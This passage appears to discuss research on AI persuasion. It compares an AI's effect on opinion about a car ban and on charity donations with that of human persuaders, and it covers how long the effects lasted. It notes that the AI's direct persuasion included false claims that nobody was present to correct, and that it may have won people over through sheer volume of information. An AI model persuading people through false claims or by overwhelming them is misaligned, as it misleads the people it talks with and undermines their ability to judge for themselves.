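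None of these explanations requires the AI to find a flaw in an argument. An AI arguing against the car ban could bring up hospitals, buses, deliveries and the cost of enforcement without noticing that the sales figures lack a comparison. The AI also talked directly to the person it was trying to persuade, with no opposing debater to correct any false claims.

The AI came closest to handling opposing arguments when it talked to people who initially opposed the proposal. Afterward, 48% of them supported it, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders. These people presumably raised objections, and the AI may have answered them well. But the researchers did not score the answers, and the AI could have persuaded these people with the same large volume of information.

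In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 also raised more money for Save the Children than professional fundraisers did. The effects on opinion had mostly faded when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months after the policy conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

Formal debates give both sides the same speaking time, which would remove much of the AI's advantage in volume. An opponent could also challenge the AI's false claims, but only if there was time to answer them all. A debater that fits more claims into the same speech could still benefit under the American rules that treat an unanswered argument as won.
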